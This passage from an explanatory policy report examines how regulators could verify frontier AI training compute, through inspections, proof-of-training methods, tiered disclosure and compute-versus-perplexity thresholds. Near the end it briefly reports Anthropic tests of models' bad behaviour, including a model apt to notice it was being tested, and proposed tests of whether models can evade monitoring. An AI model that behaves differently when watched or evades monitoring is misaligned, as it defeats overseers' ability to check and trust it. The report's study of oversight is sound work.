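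A visit isn't always conclusive either. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up non-working copies of servers for inspectors to see in place of the real machines. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should read the serial numbers and also check that the equipment works.

### Estimates from public information

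Researchers outside government can't demand records, but they can estimate a model's compute. Epoch AI uses the same hardware-based and architecture-based formulas as developers and fills in missing values with typical ones. Erben and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison in which the two methods usually agreed and differed by a factor of two at most, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Epoch AI allows for a factor of three even in its best-supported estimates.

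Epoch AI also tracks the largest AI data centres. It estimates their power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then works out roughly how many chips they can run. This amounts to a public version of the map that Erben and colleagues want regulators to keep. It has the same limitation, because images of a building and its cooling equipment can't show which model the chips inside are training.

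Outsiders' estimates can be very wrong. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated the carbon footprint of a Google project that automatically searched for a better design for a translation model. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues recalculated the footprint using the actual search process and the hardware and data centre where it ran, and got a figure 88 times lower.

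That error is much larger than a tenfold gap, which Erben and colleagues would consider implausible between two compute estimates. Carbon is harder to estimate than compute because errors about the computation combine with errors about the chips, the building and the power supply. This search also differed from an ordinary training run, so outsiders had less to go on. Google had a reason to publish better data because the outside estimate was too high. A developer has much less reason to correct an estimate that is too low. Readers in 2021 also had to trust the company's account of what happened inside its data centre, as they do now.

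### Proof that a model came from the declared training

Some researchers hope to reduce this dependence on trust by having developers or their chips produce evidence that is hard to fake. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory, which inspectors can later retrieve.
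2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and uses it to show where each snapshot came from.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that no one can secretly collect a large number of them.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If an undeclared run used a tenth of a company's 100,000 chips, a sample of 50 would miss the run only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). This assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that the company has declared every chip.

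*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector of which data produced a model. Since the amount of data largely determines the number of training steps, such a proof could also confirm how much compute was used. One of the paper's checks relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting data it has just seen. If the developer says it used certain texts at a certain point in training, the version of the model saved soon afterwards should predict those texts unusually well. In experiments, the paper's methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the attacks known from earlier research on a related kind of proof.

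Inspectors can't simply repeat the training and compare the results. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that training starts from random numbers, so two honest runs of the same procedure produce different, equally valid models. Choi and colleagues partly solve this problem by having the developer commit to its source of random numbers in advance. Inspectors can then start from a saved version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training and check whether they reach the next saved version.

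*OVIG* (2026) describes how to stop the developer from preparing only the stretches of training that inspectors will check. After training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of all the saved versions of the model. The inspector then chooses which stretches to repeat. If the developer changed a saved version after learning the choice, that version would no longer match the fingerprint.

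Small differences remain even when both sides follow the same steps, because different chips round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested this kind of checking for fine-tuning and found that the differences were small enough to tolerate. Saving the model less often reduced the slowdown in training but allowed the rounding differences to grow.

Another option is to have the training platform keep the record. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a developer submits its model, data and settings to a platform that runs the training and signs a record of it. Anyone can then check the signature to see whether anyone has altered the files. So far the platform handles only small jobs with tables and images, which are far smaller than training a language model on tens of thousands of chips. This approach also requires the developer to train on a platform that the inspector trusts.

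Even a perfect proof of this kind would verify only part of the reported total. Repeating stretches of training confirms the steps that changed the model's parameters, but the Commission's count also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. A developer could prove every training step and still leave that compute out, so the regulator would need separate evidence for it.

Chip-based systems also face a practical obstacle. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for the full system did not yet exist. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both chip-based checks and external sensors until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to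 ready, though how well these work depends on how many employees know the true figure and how loyal those employees are to the company.

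## Which competition rules would work for frontier training

Until secure chip records and proofs of training are ready, regulators have to rely on ordinary reports, company records and inspections. Research competitions have tried small versions of all three. Nobody has published a plan that applies all of their rules to frontier developers, so the table is largely inference from how the rules worked in competitions.

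| Competition rule | Version for a frontier developer | Would it work? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry needs a complete report | No sale without a complete report | Yes, for models that go on sale | Delays over missing entries |
| Every team uses the same measuring software | Every developer uses the same counting rule | Yes | Separate records for each activity |
| Teams list their hardware | Developers report chip types and chip-hours | Yes | Harm if the figures leak |
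| Teams run a reference job | An observer watches a standard job on each cluster | Only as a rough check | About an hour of the cluster's time |
| The organiser runs the system | An inspector repeats short stretches of training | Partly, once the methods work at full scale | Access to the model and its data |
| The organiser publishes every figure | The public sees ranges, the regulator sees details and an auditor sees raw logs | Yes | Less precise public figures |

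### A complete report before release

When DCASE made energy reports mandatory, the share of submissions with usable data rose from 59% to 76%. A similar rule for frontier developers would make reporting a condition of sale. In the EU, a developer would file its documentation form with the AI Office before putting the model on the market, instead of waiting for a request. It must have the form ready by then anyway, so filing it would take little extra work. The AI Office could run a script, as DCASE did, to find blank fields and impossible combinations, such as an energy figure that implies 2.7 kilowatts per H100.

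Blocking a release over one missing field would be harsh, since honest DCASE teams lost data too. The AI Office could give the developer 30 days to correct the form and stop sales only if the developer misses that deadline.

A condition of sale doesn't cover a model that the company keeps for itself. Anthropic had three unreleased models between August and November 2026, and the November one was the most capable model in use inside the company, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A report due only at release would have covered none of them. It would be better to make the report due when the main training run ends, and to enforce this with fines for models that never go on sale.

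Small developers may object to the paperwork. Erben and colleagues point out that training compute rises with cost, so a compute threshold mostly affects the developers with the most money. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million and one of 10^23 FLOP about $100,000. A report that took $10,000 of staff time would add 0.1% to the cost of the 10^25 FLOP run and 10% to the cost of the 10^23 FLOP run. Below 10^25 FLOP, a regulator could accept a compute estimate from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens and an energy estimate based on chip-hours, which should take a developer an afternoon.

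### One counting rule

DCASE teams all used CodeCarbon, so their energy figures at least came from the same method. Shared software can't standardize training compute figures in the same way, because the total depends mainly on which activities count as training. Developers therefore need a shared rule for what to count more than a shared tool.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many of them much less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the news, this figure includes reinforcement learning. But it isn't clear whether the figure also includes the compute that older models used to generate training text, which the European Commission would count.

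In the same discussion, a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, recalled an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Claude Opus 4 models. That guess assumed 8-bit numbers. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers and about half as much hardware. An outsider who knows the number of chips but assumes the wrong number format can still misestimate the compute by a factor of two or more, so a regulator needs to know the format to check the FLOP count against the hardware.

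A workable rule would have developers report each activity on its own line, including those they may exclude from the total. If the Commission later changed its list of exclusions, it could recalculate old totals without asking developers for new data. Each report would also need to state which version of the rule it followed, because a change of method, such as CodeCarbon's revision of its memory estimate, can be mistaken for a real change in the quantity being measured.

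The work is mostly bookkeeping. A developer that records tokens separately for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data from the first day can easily add them up, but one that starts recording after the run may have to guess.

### Chip types and chip-hours

Competitions usually require teams to list their hardware. Under a similar rule, a frontier developer would report the type of chip, the chip-hours, the number format and the site. This is probably the easiest rule to carry over, because developers need these figures to manage a run and other companies hold matching records. Erben and colleagues note that cloud companies could verify a customer's compute use without seeing proprietary information.

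Chip-hours for one model leave out experiments and the training of any parent model, which a company-wide total would include. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that frontier developers publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

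A regulator could compare a company's total compute use with its reports for individual models. Suppose a company used 200 million chip-hours for research and training in a year, and its model reports account for 60 million. The other 140 million may all be experiments, but the regulator would know how many chip-hours to ask about. Without the company total, the company could leave a training run out of its reports, and the regulator would have nothing to compare them with.

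### A standard job on every cluster

DCASE used its reference run to adjust energy figures for differences in hardware. Compute figures for frontier training need no such adjustment, since a FLOP is the same on every machine. But a regulator could use a standard job to measure how much computation a cluster gets from a kilowatt-hour, which would make the electricity meter a better check on the compute figure.

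Suppose the standard job takes 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation finishes it in about an hour and uses 28,000 kWh, so the cluster performs about 10^18 FLOP per kWh. If the developer's real training run uses 40 million kWh, the regulator can estimate that it took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The standard job would take about 20,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the real run's total.

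A developer that wants a low estimate has a reason to run the standard job inefficiently. If it wasted enough electricity to bring the job to 40,000 kWh, the estimate for the real run would fall to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DCASE's reference run has the same weakness. An observer would have to watch the job and be able to ask why the cluster was less efficient than others with the same chips.

The standard job should run on the whole cluster, because larger systems lose more energy to communication. It would also need a version for each family of chips. MLPerf's training tasks would be a good starting point, because chip companies already run them on their own machines. But one standard job can't represent every kind of work. Douwes and Serizel found that a single reference model worked poorly for small networks, and a frontier run that mixes training with a lot of text generation would probably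 cause similar errors.

### The AI Energy Score and closed models

An organiser can run an open model itself, but a company with a closed model won't hand it over. The AI Energy Score, which rates models by how much energy they use, has a procedure for both kinds of model. Salesforce launched it at the AI Action Summit in February 2025 with Hugging Face, the AI company Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. The first ratings covered 166 models on ten tasks, such as writing text and recognising objects in images.

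Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* has each model answer 1,000 queries for a task, ten times over, and scores it on the average GPU energy used per 1,000 queries. All the official tests use H100 GPUs. The project then divides the range from the lowest to the highest score into five equal bands and gives five stars to models in the most efficient band.

Hugging Face runs open models on its own machines. A company with a closed model downloads a software package that contains the test and CodeCarbon, and runs it on its own H100s. The package first checks that the hardware is right. The company then uploads the log files and must agree to a statement about them. It discloses the number format it used, but the model never leaves its machines.

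This protects trade secrets well and costs little, but the company runs the test alone. It could probably run a smaller model under the name of its main product, and someone who saw only the logs might not notice. Hugging Face relies on the signed statement, which it describes as the usual standard for energy-efficiency ratings.

Salesforce announced it would be the first developer to disclose the energy efficiency of its closed models under the scheme. None of the developers with the largest training runs was among the founding partners. A company whose model would get one star has little reason to volunteer, so the scheme is likely to have the same gap as MLPerf's optional power results.

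Hugging Face suggests that customers could press suppliers to disclose energy use. Its template contract would oblige a supplier to provide the score or, failing that, detailed energy and emissions figures, with possible penalties if the true consumption differed materially. A large buyer, such as a government, could therefore make disclosure a condition of sale without a new law, though it would still have to find out if a figure was false.

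The score covers only the use of models. Hugging Face says this is because people already know how to calculate training energy, while the energy of use varies with the hardware, the settings and the number of queries a machine handles at once. It also says training energy is hard to verify because outsiders often have to trust the developer's data. This difficulty matters more for disclosure, because a training run happens once, while anyone with the model can repeat 1,000 queries later.

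### Repeating parts of the run

The organisers of the Frugal AI Challenge ran every entry themselves, but an inspector of a frontier training run could at most repeat short stretches of it between saved versions of the model.

Suppose the developer divides a run into 1,000 equal stretches and the inspector repeats 30 of them. This adds 3% to the compute, or about $15 million for a run that cost as much as Grok 4. To report a low total, the developer has to hide extra training between saved versions. Thirty random checks will detect the extra training 96% of the time if it is spread over 100 stretches (1 − 0.9^30), but only 3% of the time if it is all in one. The inspector should therefore choose some stretches at random and others where the model changed unusually much.

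Security is a serious objection to these checks. The inspector needs saved versions of the model and some of its training data, and anyone who stole the model could use it without paying for the training. Copying those files to a government computer would give thieves a second target. The inspector could instead work on the developer's premises and take away only the result, but would then have to trust the developer's machines to some extent.

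Developers have begun to accept outsiders with this kind of access. The evaluators Anthropic plans to host would have much the same access to internal systems and data as its own risk assessment staff. OpenAI has also committed to hosting such evaluators, according to 机器之心. They will mainly examine safety, but since they would already be working inside the company, they could check training records with less additional risk than new inspectors.

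### What the public, the regulator and the auditor would see

MentalRiskES published every team's figures. Frontier developers have better reasons to keep theirs secret, because a rival that knows a dense model's parameter count and exact compute can work out how much training data the developer used. If the developer instead disclosed a range of 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the rival would know only that a 500-billion-parameter model was trained on 10 to 33 trillion tokens, which is much less useful.

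The ranges can be divided at the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, and once between them at 3 × 10^25. The public would then know which duties apply to a model, and the regulator could still see the exact figure.

An invented model called Heron shows how this might work. Heron uses 200 billion parameters per token. Its developer pre-trains it on 25 trillion tokens, then trains it on another trillion. During reinforcement learning, Heron generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts. An older model that uses 300 billion parameters per token generates 5 trillion tokens of private training text. Under the Commission's rules, the total comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer trains Heron in the United States, using electricity with the national average carbon intensity of 384 g per kWh.

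| Entry | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and counting rule | December 2026, Commission's 2025 guidelines | the same | the same |
| Training compute | 3–10 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 from the model and data, 4.1 × 10^25 from the chips | the calculations behind both |
| Activities counted, in 10^24 FLOP | names only | pre-training 30, later updates 1.2, written attempts 4.0, private training text 3.0 | token counts and job records |
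| Activities left out, in 10^24 FLOP | names only | experiments 12, evaluations 0.5 | job records |
| Chips | nothing | 33 million H100-hours, 16-bit numbers, 35% utilisation | logs and cloud bills for days the auditor picks |
| Energy | 30–100 million kWh | 46 million kWh, including cooling | meter readings and electricity bills |
| Emissions | 10,000–30,000 tons of CO2e | 18,000 tons, with the site and carbon intensity | electricity contracts |
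| Standard job | nothing | 28,000 kWh for 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | the observer's notes |
| Repeated stretches | passed | 30 repeated, all matched | saved models and data, on the developer's premises |

The regulator can check several of these entries against each other. The energy and chip-hours imply 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible. The two compute estimates differ by 8%. At the standard job's 10^18 FLOP per kWh, 46 million kWh would mean 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20% more than the reported total. That gap is unsurprising because the standard job includes only training, and chips tend to do less arithmetic per kilowatt-hour when they generate text.

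The auditor's main task would be to check how the developer labeled its computing jobs. If the developer labeled part of the real training as an experiment, the training total would be too low even if every measurement on the form were correct. The auditor would need to read the job records to find this out.

The public figures for energy and emissions have to be ranges too. If the developer published emissions of 18,000 tons and named the United States as the country, anyone could divide by the American carbon intensity, get about 47 million kWh and estimate the compute from that. Using ranges is a real loss for people who want to know the climate impact. The developer could make up for some of it by publishing an exact yearly total for all its training, but if it trained only one large model that year, the total would reveal that model's figure.

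Trade secrecy is a weaker objection than it was a few months ago. In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well its models had learned in pre-training, including an unreleased one. Pachocki (2026) acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. McCandlish's "less than 10^26" is in effect a public range. But both companies chose what to publish and when, and McCandlish didn't name the models.

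Governments might also worry that a foreign state could use a central register of compute figures to learn how much it needs to match a given model. The tiers reduce this risk because the developer keeps the detailed logs and the regulator holds only a page of totals, which it still has to guard.

### Compute, perplexity and capability

Even an accurate compute figure may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. California's and New York's laws use that threshold, so they may exempt some of the most capable models from duties that lawmakers meant for them.

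On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers instead agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. For example, a model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

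OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for similar limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up.

OpenAI released the loss of 13 models on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Nobody could have worked out from training compute alone how much of this decline came from better methods.

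Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

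| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

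Kaplan's second problem is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for instance by changing how it ends pre-training or by training the model to do something besides predict the next token. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but a developer would lose sales if it made its finished product look less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that could be very capable but would have infinite perplexity because it never writes the letter Z. They still support the proposal, and suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data to look for subtler tricks.

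The third problem is that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. In Anthropic's tests of four recent models, the one with the largest pre-training base scored lowest for bad behaviour, at 2.67, while the one with the smallest scored 3.19. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

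Loss figures from different companies aren't comparable either. Anthropic's strongest released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but each company used its own data and units. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models also divide text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Competition organisers routinely do this and keep the test data secret so that nobody can train on it. This rule may suit perplexity better than compute, since an evaluator can remeasure a finished model's perplexity but not the compute used to train it.

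A lower perplexity score doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model of a common type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity. The result matters less for an average over a large test set.

Compute and loss each miss some improvements that the other detects. The Commission's compute total includes reinforcement learning, so it would rise between GPT-4o and o3, even though the two models' loss hardly differs. Loss falls when a developer finds a better pre-training method, even if compute stays the same. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the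 figures.

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, while the other measures need at least a partly trained model. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that compute was the best available proxy before deployment and that other metrics did worse on the qualities a regulator needs. They also recommended reviewing the thresholds regularly. For example, if new methods let developers reach the same capability with a third of the compute, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^25 to cover the same models.

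According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. Lawmakers can't yet tell whether that would be low enough, because "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24. They would need the developers' figures to choose the threshold.
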